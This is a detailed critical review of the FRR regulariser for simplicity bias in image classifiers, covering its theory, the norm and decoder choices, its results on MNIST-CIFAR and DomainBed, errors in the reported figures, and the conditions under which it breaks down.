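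With a linear decoder, the penalty depends only on the direction of the head's weights, because doubling their length and halving the decoder's weights leaves the rebuilt features unchanged. The cross-entropy loss also depends on length, and longer weights can bring it as close to zero as we like in any direction that separates the classes. If training went on for long enough, this loss would be negligible in every such direction, and the penalty, rather than the margin as in standard training, would determine which one the head ended up with, however small λ_L was. But a few thousand steps may be far too few to reach that point, and with a small λ_L the head could stay close to where cross-entropy alone would put it.

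The third stage is FRR-FLFT, for fixed linear fine-tuning. Now the head and the decoder are frozen with the values W* and φ* that they reached in the second stage, and the backbone is trained to solve

min over θ of L_CE(W*, θ) + λ_FLFT · L_FRR(θ, W*, φ*).

Addepalli and colleagues call this "sharpening" the features. The last two stages are in this order because Kumar and others (2022) suggested that training the head before the rest of the network makes the network more robust to distribution shift. Both stages are short compared with the first. On a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, standard training took 500 epochs and each later stage took 20.

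The head stays frozen in the third stage because, if it were trained with the backbone, the backbone could easily come to output only copies of one simple feature. As long as that feature predicts the training labels, the classification loss is low, and the penalty is low too because a single repeated feature is trivial to rebuild from the logits. The regulariser would then encourage the replication it is meant to counteract. If the head can change, the backbone can also halve all its features while the head doubles its weights, a problem the paper doesn't mention. This halves the reconstruction error without changing the logits or improving the network. With a frozen head, smaller features mean smaller logits and a higher classification loss, which removes the advantage of shrinking them.

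Freezing the head doesn't guarantee that the features won't collapse to a degenerate solution, although Addepalli and colleagues write that it "makes sure" of this. Suppose there is a single score, the sum of two features x₁ and x₂, and the decoder rebuilds each feature as half the score. If the backbone replaces x₂ with another copy of x₁, the score becomes 2x₁, the decoder outputs x₁ for both features, and the penalty is zero, even though neither the head nor the decoder has changed. Something else must prevent this collapse in practice, perhaps the fact that fine-tuning is short and starts from features that haven't collapsed. Freezing the head did give better results than fine-tuning every layer in their experiments.

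### The toy problem, solved

In the earlier toy data, the features x₁ = y + n₁ and x₂ = y + n₂ predicted the label y equally well, but with five copies of x₁, the maximum-margin head gave x₁ five times as much total weight as x₂. Addepalli and colleagues prove that FRR removes this imbalance. Among all heads that classify every training example correctly, the one with the smallest reconstruction error gives the copies of x₁ the same total weight as x₂. The reconstruction error here is the square of the largest error on any learned feature, averaged over the data.

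Only the total weights matter for the score, so let p be the total weight on the copies of x₁ and q the weight on x₂. The score is s = p x₁ + q x₂. The best linear decoder for a feature xᵢ is the ordinary least-squares one, which multiplies the score by E[s xᵢ]/E[s²] and leaves a mean squared error of

E[xᵢ²] − E[s xᵢ]² / E[s²].

Each feature has E[xᵢ²] = 1 + 1/12 = 13/12, because the noise has a variance of 1/12. Both features contain y, so E[x₁x₂] = 1. Therefore E[s x₁] = 13p/12 + q.

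The proof in the appendix of the 2022 version gives this quantity as 13p/12. It leaves out the term q, as if the two features were uncorrelated, although it includes the correlation when it computes E[s²]. The omission raises the balanced head's calculated worst-feature error from about 0.042, the correct value, to about 0.82. A smaller mismatch is that the proposition takes the largest error within each example and then averages, while the proof averages each feature's error first and then takes the largest.

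The conclusion is still true, and a short argument establishes it under either reading.

In any example, the larger of the two squared errors is at least their average, so a lower bound on the average is also a lower bound on the larger squared error.

A plot of x₁ against x₂ shows a stretched cloud, with variance 25/12 along the diagonal x₁ = x₂ and 1/12 across it (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). A linear decoder with a single score as input can only produce points on one line through the origin. One line can't capture the variation in both directions, so the mean squared errors on the two features must add up to at least 1/12. Their average is therefore at least 1/24, or about 0.042, and the larger of the two errors must also be at least that large.

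For any number of copies, the balanced head reaches this limit. With p = q = 1, the decoder halves the score and rebuilds both features as (x₁ + x₂)/2. The errors are (x₁ − x₂)/2 and (x₂ − x₁)/2, which are equal in size in every example and each have a mean square of 1/24. No other choice of total weights reaches the limit, because the sum of the errors equals 1/12 only if the line is the diagonal and the score is proportional to x₁ + x₂. A score proportional to −(x₁ + x₂) would rebuild the features equally well, but it puts every example on the wrong side.

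Putting the missing term back also gives a simple formula for the errors:

error on x₁ = 25q² / (144 E[s²]), and error on x₂ = 25p² / (144 E[s²]).

The error on each feature is proportional to the square of the weight on the other feature. A head that relies on x₁ alone (q = 0) rebuilds x₁ perfectly and leaves an error of 25/156, about 0.160, on x₂. The maximum-margin head, which weights x₁ five times as heavily as x₂, leaves errors of 0.005 on x₁ and 0.114 on x₂. Moving weight from x₁ to x₂ raises the error on x₁ and lowers the error on x₂, so the larger error is smallest when the two errors are equal.

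These numbers also show that the signal is weak. Because x₁ and x₂ both follow the label, the decoder can rebuild about 85% of the variance of x₂ (1.083) even when the head ignores x₂, so the penalty can act only through the remaining 15%.

Addepalli and colleagues also trained classifiers on 500 points per class drawn from this distribution. When the data contained five copies of one feature, a support vector machine relied mostly on the copied feature, while FRR used both features equally, as the proposition predicts. They tuned both methods on validation data that resembled the shifted test data. This is more information than FRR is supposed to need, although it shouldn't affect the direction of the result.

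### The choice of norm

The proof depends on the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, which is the largest absolute error among the features. In the experiments, Addepalli and colleagues used either this norm or the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute errors. Their DomainBed search allowed ℓ1 and two versions of the maximum norm. One finds the largest absolute error in each example and averages these over the batch. The other averages each feature's absolute error over the batch and takes the largest average.

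Addepalli and colleagues don't calculate the effect of the other norms in the toy problem, so the figures below come from a separate calculation on the same data. They compare three heads when the backbone produces five copies of x₁ and one of x₂, and they leave out the classification loss because all three heads separate the classes.

| Reconstruction error | Equal total weights | Maximum-margin head (5 to 1) | x₁ only | Total weights with the lowest error |
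|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest mean squared error on any feature | 0.042 | 0.114 | 0.160 | 1 to 1 |
| Sum of squared errors (squared ℓ2) | 0.250 | 0.136 | 0.160 | 5.28 to 1 |
| Sum of absolute errors (ℓ1) | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.33 | x₁ only |

(For the ℓ1 row, the decoder divides the score by the total weight. A slightly better decoder would lower the last two errors by one or two per cent.)

Squared ℓ2 is the usual loss for an autoencoder, but it would defeat the purpose here. It adds up the errors on every copy of x₁, so an error on x₁ counts five times as much as the same error on x₂. By the formulas above, the sum is proportional to (5q² + p²)/E[s²]. With r = p/q, setting the derivative to zero gives r² − (13/3)r − 5 = 0, whose positive solution is 5.28. Reconstruction would then favour x₁ slightly more strongly than the maximum-margin head does.

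More generally, *σ-PCA* (2023) explains that a linear autoencoder trained with squared error finds the same subspace as principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Five copies of a feature contribute five times as much variance as one, so the direction of greatest variance leans towards the copied feature. Replacing the maximum norm with the more familiar squared error would therefore bring back the effect that the regulariser is meant to remove.

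The ℓ1 norm is worse still. With equal weights, each of the six learned features has an average absolute error of 1/6, for a total of 1. A head that uses only x₁ rebuilds all five copies perfectly and has an error of about 1/3 on x₂. The total error keeps falling as the weight on x₂ is reduced to zero. Even without extra copies, equal weights don't minimise the ℓ1 norm, because they give a total error of 1/3 and using either feature alone gives very slightly less.

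Only the maximum norm is unaffected by copies, because repeating a number in a list doesn't change the largest one. This is true of both versions in the DomainBed search. For each, the average absolute error is 1/6 with equal weights and about 1/3 with x₁ alone.

The search could also select ℓ1, so some of the gains on DomainBed may come from a penalty that the theory doesn't cover and that pushes the head in the wrong direction in the toy problem. ℓ1 may still work on real networks. The norms lead to different results in the toy problem because two features have to share one score. With two independent scores, the head could carry x₁ in one and x₂ in the other, and the error would be zero under every norm. How much the choice of norm matters for a real network therefore depends on how many distinct features it has learned compared with its number of classes.

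The maximum norm does depend on the size of a feature. Suppose there is one copy of each feature, but the backbone outputs 3x₁ instead of x₁. An error on that feature now counts three times as much, and the maximum norm is lowest when x₁ contributes three times as much to the score as x₂. With the maximum-margin head, x₁ would contribute nine times as much, as in the earlier example of gradient starvation with a strong colour feature. FRR therefore reduces an imbalance due to size, but only removes an imbalance completely when it is due to copies. Rescaling the learned features to the same spread before the second stage would remove the rest, at least in the toy problem.

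### Stricter and looser constraints

The choice of decoder determines how much the penalty constrains the head. Addepalli and colleagues tried two alternatives to the free linear decoder on DomainBed, and both did worse overall. One was a two-layer neural network. The other was tied to the head, so that φ consisted of the head's own weights.

They suggest that the two-layer decoder makes the constraint too weak, because it can rebuild a complex feature from only a small amount of information in the logits. Suppose colour and shape in the swan-and-bear example are each +1 or −1 and vary independently. If the head puts weight 3 on colour and weight 1 on shape, the score 3 × colour + shape has four possible values, 4, 2, −2 and −4, one for each combination of colour and shape. A nonlinear decoder can therefore rebuild both features without error, and it could still do so if the weight on shape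 were 0.01. The penalty would be zero in both cases, so it would not push the head to use shape more. The best linear decoder, in contrast, leaves a mean squared error of 0.9 on shape, out of a total variance of 1, and the head can lower this error only by giving shape more weight.

There is good evidence that a strong decoder can recover a lot of information from ordinary logits. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reconstructs images from the logits of photograph classifiers that weren't trained to make their logits invertible. These logits contain rich information about each image's visual details and about the objects in the scene and their arrangement. Earlier attempts failed because their inversion models weren't powerful enough. So a powerful enough decoder can achieve a low reconstruction error even if the head hardly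 uses most of the features. A weak decoder is useful because it can only find information that has a substantial, direct effect on the logits.

According to Addepalli and colleagues, tying the decoder to the head restricts W much more tightly than a free decoder does, which lowers accuracy even on data like the training data. Tying also causes a problem in the toy example that they don't discuss. With five copies of x₁, equal total weights require the weight on x₂ to be five times the weight on each copy. A free decoder can compensate for this, but a tied decoder rebuilds the features with the same weights, so its version of x₂ is five times as large as its version of x₁. The two should be about equally large, because both features follow the label. Even with the best overall scaling, the worst-feature error of the balanced head is about 0.50. A head with equal weights on all six learned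 features, which is the maximum-margin direction, can reduce this error to 0.12 or less. So with a tied decoder, the number of copies matters again, even with the maximum norm.

A still more direct way to stop a head from discarding information is to constrain its weights without using the data. Addepalli and colleagues tested this too, by penalising the size of WWᵀ − I, where I is the identity matrix. WWᵀ can't equal the identity when there are fewer logits than learned features. It comes closest when the weights are orthonormal, meaning that each class's weight vector has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. This penalty barely changed how much the network used the complex feature. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that it may be too stringent, and that FRR is more flexible because it applies only to features that occur in the training data.

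Earlier work on independent component analysis, a method for separating data into independent sources, makes the relationship between the two constraints precise. That method normally requires orthonormal weights, which is a problem if we want to learn more features than there are inputs. Le, Karpenko and colleagues, in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, replaced the requirement with a soft penalty on reconstruction error, using a tied decoder and squared error. They proved a lemma that *(Yet) Another Theoretical Model of Thinking* (2015) restates. In the notation used here, it says that

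average of ‖f − WWᵀf‖² = ‖(WWᵀ − I) E Λ^½‖²,

where the columns of E are the principal directions of the data, Λ holds the variance along each of them, and the norm on the right is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Reconstruction error is therefore the orthonormality penalty with each direction weighted by how much the data vary along it. A direction in which the features never vary, such as the difference between two copies of colour, costs nothing. The plain orthonormality penalty counts that direction as much as any other.

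This supports the claim that reconstruction is more flexible. But the toy problem suggests that orthonormality failed less because it is strict than because it doesn't favor one feature over another. With only one score, there is only one list of weights, with no others for it to be orthogonal to, so the constraint only fixes its length at 1. The balanced head, the maximum-margin head and the head that uses only x₁ can all be rescaled to length 1 without changing which class they predict, so all three can satisfy the constraint equally well.

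## Measured gains under distribution shift

Addepalli and colleagues first tried FRR on the coloured 1s and 5s, where the backbone had 26 colour features and four shape features. They kept that backbone and trained only the head with the penalty. Accuracy rose from 59.1% to 64.9% on randomly coloured digits, but it fell from 99.9% to 99.6% on images like the training data. The output's average correlation with the colour features fell from 0.81 to 0.71, and its correlation with the shape features rose from 0.61 to 0.65.

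The backbone didn't change, so the gain comes entirely from how the head weights existing features. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the penalty, because the paper doesn't report a score for a head retrained on this dataset without the penalty, or how much scores vary across repeated runs.

FRR is designed to give colour and shape equal influence, not to favour shape, so even a perfectly balanced head would make many mistakes here. If the test colours are as clearly red or green as the training colours, colour agrees with the digit in half the images, and a balanced head gets those right. In the other half, the two features roughly cancel out and the head is close to guessing, so it would score about 75% overall. A head that used only colour would score 50%. FRR scores 64.9%, so it corrects only part of the imbalance between colour and shape.

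The backbone could support a better classifier than the balanced one. Each of the four shape features has a correlation above 0.9 with the digit. If that holds on randomly coloured images, a cutoff on one of these features misclassifies at most 19% of them (by Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far to one side of its mean). But to choose that cutoff over a rule based on colour, someone has to know that shape is the reliable feature.

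### Ten digits and ten photographs

The next experiment extends MNIST-CIFAR from two classes to ten. Each digit always appears with the same class of CIFAR-10 photograph, so either one alone predicts the label perfectly. Addepalli and colleagues used one ResNet-18 for the digits and another for the photographs. Each network produces 512 features, and a single head receives all 1,024.

Separate backbones made it easy to remove one source of information. To measure how well the head classifies from the photograph alone, the researchers replaced the 512 digit features with their average over all MNIST images. After standard training, the network classified 51.92% of images correctly this way. When the researchers averaged the photograph features instead, it classified 97.44% correctly.

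The network clearly relies more on the digit, but 51.92% is far above the 10% that guessing would give, so it also uses the photograph. In the two-class data, by contrast, Shah and colleagues found total neglect of the more complex feature. The separate backbones may partly explain the difference. A single network that receives the whole image can devote all its filters to the digit, whereas the second ResNet-18 here receives only photographs.

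Averaging is also an easier test than shuffling. The toy head that favours colour recognises a polar bear when colour is set to its average of zero, but calls it a swan when colour is not averaged. Addepalli and colleagues compare their dataset to the swans and bears, but they report no accuracy for images in which the digit contradicts the photograph. Their "out-of-distribution" scores measure how well the network does when the simple feature is uninformative, and it could do much worse when that feature points to the wrong class.

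These are the main results, averaged over five runs:

| Backbone | Head | Accuracy from photographs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Original | 51.92% |
| Standard training | Retrained with cross-entropy | 52.73% |
| Standard training | Retrained with the orthonormality penalty | 52.87% |
| Standard training | Retrained with FRR (FRR-L) | 59.13% |
| Standard training | Retrained on shuffled digits | 65.10% |
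| After both FRR stages | FRR-L head, frozen | 68.12% |
| After both FRR stages | Retrained on shuffled digits | 77.35% |
| Trained from scratch on shuffled digits | Its own | 88.52% |

Replacing the head and training it for another 20 epochs with cross-entropy made almost no difference. The reconstruction penalty raised accuracy from 52.73% to 59.13%, a gain of 6.4 points. (Addepalli and colleagues report 7.21 points because they compare FRR-L with the original network.) The orthonormality penalty added only 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

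When the digits are shuffled, only the photographs predict the label, so a linear head trained on those images shows how accurately the label can be predicted from the photograph features. On the original backbone, this head reached 65.10% accuracy. FRR-L closed about half of the gap between 52.73% and 65.10%, and unlike the head trained on shuffled digits, it used only the original training data.

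The last row of the table shows how accurately the same architecture classifies photographs when it must rely on them. The standard network falls 36.6 points short. A different head recovers about 13 of those points, so that part of the shortfall comes from the head. The other 23 points reflect features that the backbone lacks, or at least doesn't represent in a form that a linear head can use. So on this dataset "learned but outweighed" explains only about a third of the shortfall. Its real share may be smaller, because a head can often extract something from an untrained backbone, and the experiment didn't control for this.

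Retraining the head can't recover features the backbone hasn't learned, so the third stage, fine-tuning the network, is important. Addepalli and colleagues did this in four ways, starting from either the head retrained with cross-entropy or the FRR-L head.

| Fine-tuning method | Starting from the cross-entropy head | Starting from the FRR-L head |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 52.73% | 59.13% |
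| Cross-entropy, all layers | 53.33% | 61.75% |
| Cross-entropy, head frozen | 53.67% | 63.73% |
| FRR, all layers | 54.12% | 62.13% |
| FRR, head frozen | 60.02% | 68.12% |

Adding the penalty to fine-tuning gained less than one point when all layers could change. It gained 6.4 points with the cross-entropy head frozen and 4.4 with the FRR-L head frozen. This is consistent with the concern that a network with a trainable head can satisfy the penalty by simplifying its features.

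The full method gains 16.2 points in total. Of these, 0.8 come from retraining the head, 6.4 from the penalty on the head, 4.6 from fine-tuning the backbone with cross-entropy while the FRR-L head stays frozen, and 4.4 from the penalty during fine-tuning. The 4.6-point gain also depends on FRR, because the same fine-tuning gained only about one point when it started from the cross-entropy head.

The comparison also shows that the timing of the penalty matters. A network with the penalty only during head training reached 63.73%, and one with it only during fine-tuning reached 60.02%. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) found the same pattern with two other remedies for simplicity bias on a similar dataset. Both worked less well during fine-tuning than during head training, and one lost up to 4% in accuracy. The paper's explanation is that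 fine-tuning may be too late, because the head has already determined which features it will preserve.

The backbone also improved. A head trained on shuffled digits got 77.35% on the final backbone, 12 points more than on the original. FRR's own head got 68.12%, about nine points less, so it still didn't make full use of the backbone's features. Addepalli and colleagues didn't run this check on the backbone they fine-tuned with cross-entropy alone, so we don't know how much of the improvement is due to the penalty.

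These gains didn't reduce accuracy on the digits, which rose from 97.44% to 99.45% with the photographs averaged out. Because ordinary test accuracy stayed between 99.8% and 99.9% for every network in the second table, ordinary validation data can't show which penalty strength makes a network use the photographs most. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the strength for this dataset.

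### DomainBed

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which feature was simple. DomainBed, a benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in 2020, tests performance on new kinds of images without separating the features. Addepalli and colleagues used five of its datasets, which *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes:

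- PACS has 9,991 images in seven categories, as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- VLCS combines four collections of photographs, with 10,729 images in five categories.
- OfficeHome has about 15,600 images in 65 categories, as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.
- TerraIncognita has 24,788 photographs of wild animals in ten categories, from camera traps at four locations.
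- DomainNet has 586,575 images in 345 categories and six styles, including sketches and infographics.

Each style, collection or location is a domain. The experimenter trains a network on all the domains except one, tests it on the one left out, repeats this for every domain and averages the results. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) describes the protocol as using 80% of the images from the training domains for training and 20% for validation. Addepalli and colleagues followed a selection rule that allows only the validation images to guide the choice of settings such as learning rate and penalty strength. Tuning on the test domain would defeat the purpose, because in practice nobody has those data in advance.

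According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used DomainBed to evaluate 14 methods in the same way and found that their reported gains came largely from inconsistent protocols. In a fair comparison, none of the methods was consistently better than standard training.

FRR started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the usual choice at the time. Addepalli and colleagues tried eight random combinations of settings for each test domain and averaged over five random seeds. They also combined FRR with SWAD, a method that averages the network's weights over many training steps. These are their results from 2022, in per cent:

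| Dataset | Standard training | FRR-L | Both FRR stages | SWAD | SWAD with FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 89.2 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 44.2 | 45.1 | 46.5 | 46.2 |
| Average | 63.3 | 65.7 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 67.9 |

FRR raised the average by 3.5 points over standard training and by one point over SWAD, but the gains varied widely across datasets. Over standard training, TerraIncognita improved by 8.0 points, which accounted for nearly half of the average gain, while VLCS improved by only 0.1. When FRR was added to SWAD, TerraIncognita accounted for about 70% of the gain, and OfficeHome and DomainNet each fell by 0.3.

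FRR's lead over MIRO, the best competing method that didn't average weights, depends even more on TerraIncognita. MIRO uses a regulariser based on mutual information and averaged 65.9%, 0.9 points less than FRR. But MIRO did better on VLCS and OfficeHome, and without TerraIncognita the two methods have almost the same average.

FRR may work especially well on TerraIncognita because each camera trap photographs the same scenery repeatedly. A network can therefore associate an animal with the place where it usually appears, and that association breaks at a new location. A method that makes the head use more features should help here. But Addepalli and colleagues didn't examine which features the networks used on DomainBed, so the higher accuracy isn't direct evidence that simplicity bias decreased.

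### Is the penalty responsible?

The DomainBed experiments lack the control used in the ten-class experiment, where a head retrained with cross-entropy separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of further training. On DomainBed, FRR-L adds 3,000 training steps and the final stage adds another 5,000 (5,000 and 10,000 respectively on DomainNet), and the paper doesn't report what the same number of extra steps would achieve without the penalty. A full training run normally lasts 5,000 steps, or 15,000 on DomainNet, in the protocol that *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) follows.

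The baseline may not come from the same set of runs as the FRR scores. Its five scores are identical to those in *Cross Contrasting Feature Perturbation for Domain Generalization* (2023), which suggests that both papers copied them from DomainBed's published results. The appendix to Addepalli and colleagues' paper lists a second set of scores for standard training, which average 64.2% instead of 63.3% and reduce FRR's average gain to about 2.6 points. With these scores as the baseline, the gain on DomainNet shrinks from 4.2 points to 1.1, and the gain on TerraIncognita from 8.0 to 6.3.

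Standard training had more room for improvement than either set of scores implies. *ERM++* (2023) presents a better-tuned version as a new baseline and argues that other methods should build on it. With vision transformers, this version outperformed the old baseline by 15%. A fair test of FRR today would have to start from a similarly tuned baseline.

The decoder ablation gives another reason for doubt. Addepalli and colleagues compared three decoders on three datasets, changing only the head:

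| Dataset | Standard training | FRR-L, free linear decoder | FRR-L, tied decoder | FRR-L, two-layer decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 85.7 | 85.2 | 84.6 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 68.4 | 68.2 | 65.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 53.7 | 49.4 | 52.5 |
| Average | 66.0 | 69.3 | 67.6 | 67.6 |

The free linear decoder performs best on every dataset, as one would expect from the theory. But the two-layer decoder still gains 6.4 points on TerraIncognita, while losing 0.9 points on each of the other datasets. If this decoder constrains the head too weakly, as the researchers suggest, it is odd that it keeps most of the benefit on the dataset where FRR helps most. Some of the TerraIncognita gain may come simply from retraining the head, perhaps with a better learning rate.

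A comparison with a head retrained with cross-entropy for the same number of steps would settle this. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) freezes the backbone for every method, so that differences in accuracy on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome come from the training objective. The second stage of FRR already uses a frozen backbone, so the same design would be easy to apply.

### Errors in the reported numbers

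Several figures in the 2022 paper contradict each other. The text reports gains of 8% on DomainNet and 5% on TerraIncognita, but the main table shows the larger gain on TerraIncognita, with 8.0 points against 4.2 on DomainNet. The decoder ablation lists the average for standard training as 65.3, but the three scores average 66.0, which matches the table above it. This error makes the alternative decoders look better relative to standard training than they were.

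SWAD with FRR averages 52.8% across the four TerraIncognita locations in the appendix, but 53.2% in the main table. With the lower figure, the overall gain over SWAD is about 0.8 points instead of one. SMA, another weight-averaging method, scores much higher in the appendix than in the main table, for example 95.5% against 87.5% on PACS and 82.0% against 70.6% on OfficeHome. The higher scores probably come from a larger pretrained network, which would make them the wrong comparison for a ResNet-50.

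The abstract for the ICLR version by Addepalli and colleagues doesn't resolve any of this. It repeats the claimed gain of "up to 15%" on semi-synthetic data, although the 2022 results show a gain of 16.2 points, and it contains no DomainBed scores. Netrapalli's slides repeat the 67.9% for FRR with SWAD but give 66.8% for SWAD alone. They also report 68.4% for FRR combined with another of the group's methods, which uses adversarial fine-tuning and distillation.

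The errors don't change the sign of any main result, but they make differences of a few tenths of a point meaningless. Methods on DomainBed often differ by only about that much.

### DomainBed after 2022

Researchers still use DomainBed in 2026. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* tests a new optimiser on the same five datasets with the same kind of ResNet-50. Other papers have added harder data. For example, *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) keeps the DomainBed protocol but includes NICO++, a newer collection with six domains and 60 classes.

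FRR's scores are no longer close to the best on some of these datasets, mainly because of better pretraining. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions from the web, made the largest difference. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier on features from a large version of CLIP averages 98.59% on PACS, where FRR got 87.5% in 2022 and 89.2% with SWAD. *SHED* (2026) reports 82.4% on OfficeHome for CLIP with no training on that dataset, and 87.7% for the best methods built on CLIP. FRR's best score on OfficeHome was 70.3%.

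TerraIncognita is an exception. CLIP gets only 33.4% on it without further training, and a CLIP-based version of MIRO gets 54.3%, about the same as FRR, which uses a much older backbone.

It is hard to tell how much of CLIP's success on supposedly unseen domains is generalisation, because it may have seen sketches, cartoons and clip art of the same objects during pretraining. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites Mayilvahanan and others (2025), who argued that the apparent success of large pretrained models on such tasks is often an "illusion" caused by contaminated data. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) addresses this by splitting DomainBed's images into those that pretraining had already aligned well with their labels and those that it hadn't. DomainNet and VLCS had the largest share of poorly aligned images. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models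 with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) argues that the existing benchmarks have too few classes and images to test models like CLIP properly.

Pretraining on ImageNet raises a milder version of the same problem, and this one does affect FRR. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) found that after supervised pretraining, training only a new head on a frozen backbone could beat fine-tuning the whole network. That advantage disappeared when pretraining used no labels. According to the paper, this suggests that ImageNet's labels leak information about the test domains, so models should be pretrained without labels or trained from scratch. Addepalli and colleagues report DomainBed results only for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so some of the features FRR brings into use may have come from that pretraining rather than from the training domains.

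Addepalli has since worked with models like CLIP as well. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Addepalli and others on using vision-language models to improve domain generalisation.

### No independent test

No other group seems to have published a test of FRR, so all the accuracy figures come from its inventors. Two later papers on simplicity bias, *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features* (2024) and *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), cite the ICLR paper, but no later paper appears to run the method as a baseline.

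*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) allows a rough comparison with later methods. It lists scores for ResNet-50 methods on four of the five datasets, all except VLCS. Standard training averages 59.8% and a method called SAGM 61.9%. FRR's 2022 scores, without SWAD, average 64.0% on the same four. Nearly two-thirds of its lead over SAGM comes from TerraIncognita, where FRR scores 54.1% and SAGM 48.8%. Because the scores come from separate experiments with different amounts of training, they don't show that FRR is better, but they do make the lack of a replication more regrettable. In the same table, replacing the ResNet-50 with a small transformer raises standard training's average to 61.9%, the same gain as switching to SAGM.

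## Where reconstruction from the logits breaks down

FRR trains the head to pass on what the backbone has learned, so its success depends on what the learned features contain and how they vary. Netrapalli's slides list two conditions as caveats, independent variation within a class and relatively diverse representations. His slides for another talk, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, call them requirements. More conditions follow from the mathematics and from how networks behave late in training.

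### Features the backbone never learned

Retraining the head can't recover a feature that the backbone hasn't learned. Fine-tuning does change the backbone, but its penalty compares the features rebuilt from the logits only with the backbone's own features, so it doesn't reward learning a new input feature. In the ten-class experiment, fine-tuning improved photograph features that the backbone already had.

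*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network that learns exclusive-or from data that also contain a spurious feature with a simple linear link to the label. The correct label depends on whether two bits differ, so neither bit predicts it alone. The two features compete during training, and the spurious one eventually suppresses the exclusive-or. The paper proves that the spurious feature inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. The network's hidden units are its learned features, so they might contain very little of the exclusive-or for FRR to use.

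Addepalli and colleagues suggest applying FRR on top of methods that train the backbone to learn more diverse features. That would address this condition directly, but the extra diversity would come from those methods.

### Features that vary together within a class

The toy data, with features x₁ = y + n₁ and x₂ = y + n₂, show why independent variation matters. Let s now be the variance of each noise term, which was 1/12 before.

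With equal weights, the error on each feature is half the difference between n₁ and n₂, so its mean square is s/2. If the head uses only x₁, the decoder has to use x₁ as its estimate of x₂. The error is then roughly n₂ − n₁, with a mean square of about 2s. (The best decoder does slightly better, with (2s + s²)/(1 + s).)

| Noise variance s | Worst-feature error, equal weights | Worst-feature error, x₁ only | Difference |
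|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 0.042 | 0.160 | 0.119 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The head that uses only x₁ always has about four times the error of the head with equal weights, but the cross-entropy loss competes with the difference between their errors, multiplied by the penalty strength. At s = 0.01 this difference is an eighth of its original size. A larger penalty strength can make up for that, but at s = 0 the penalty has no effect at any strength. With the unsquared norm the difference shrinks more slowly, because the errors scale with the square root of s. At s = 0.01 it is still about a third of its original size.

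Even when features vary within a class, the penalty's preference for using both is weaker if they vary together. If the two noise terms have a correlation of r, both errors are multiplied by 1 − r. For example, if whiter swans tend to have longer necks, with a correlation of 0.9, the preference falls by 90%. The logits can then contain most of the information about neck length even if the head uses only colour.

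FRR did well on datasets that satisfy this condition unusually closely. In ten-class MNIST-CIFAR, the digit and the photograph share a class, but how someone wrote a particular 3 is presumably unrelated to which photograph appears beside it. Natural photographs may not satisfy the condition.

### One logit or ten

A linear decoder given one logit can only produce feature lists on a single line. Given ten logits, it can only produce lists in a ten-dimensional subspace. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) notes that principal component analysis gives the best possible linear encoder and decoder for squared error.

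This puts a lower limit on the reconstruction error. Let v₁ be the variation along the strongest principal direction of the learned features, v₂ the variation along the next strongest, and so on up to v_m. (We measure variation from zero, because the decoder has no constant term.) With k logits,

total mean squared error ≥ v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + … + v_m.

Suppose the learned features vary equally in 30 independent directions. Whatever the head, one logit then leaves at least 29/30 of the variation unexplained, and ten logits leave at least 20/30. The worst error on any one learned feature is at least the average error, so the maximum norm of the error has a lower limit too.

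FRR can still encourage the head to use a mixture of features when it can't reconstruct them all, as in the toy problem with its single score. But the incentive to use any one feature weakens as more features share that score. Suppose there are m features, each equal to y plus its own noise. Ignoring one of them raises that feature's reconstruction error from (1 − 1/m)s to about (1 + 1/(m − 1))s. The increase is 1.5s with two features but only about 0.21s with ten.

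Using more logits relaxes the limit but creates another problem, which Addepalli and colleagues don't discuss. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The head can therefore make a feature recoverable without using it for classification. Suppose a two-class network has logits x₂ + x₁ and x₂ − x₁. Their difference is 2x₁, so the prediction depends only on colour. Their sum is 2x₂, so a linear decoder can recover shape exactly. The penalty is therefore zero even though the network still misclassifies a polar bear as a swan.

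The proof for the toy problem and the network for the coloured 1s and 5s avoid this by using a single score. A network with one logit per class can store one such unused number per image. Subtracting the average logit before decoding would remove it.

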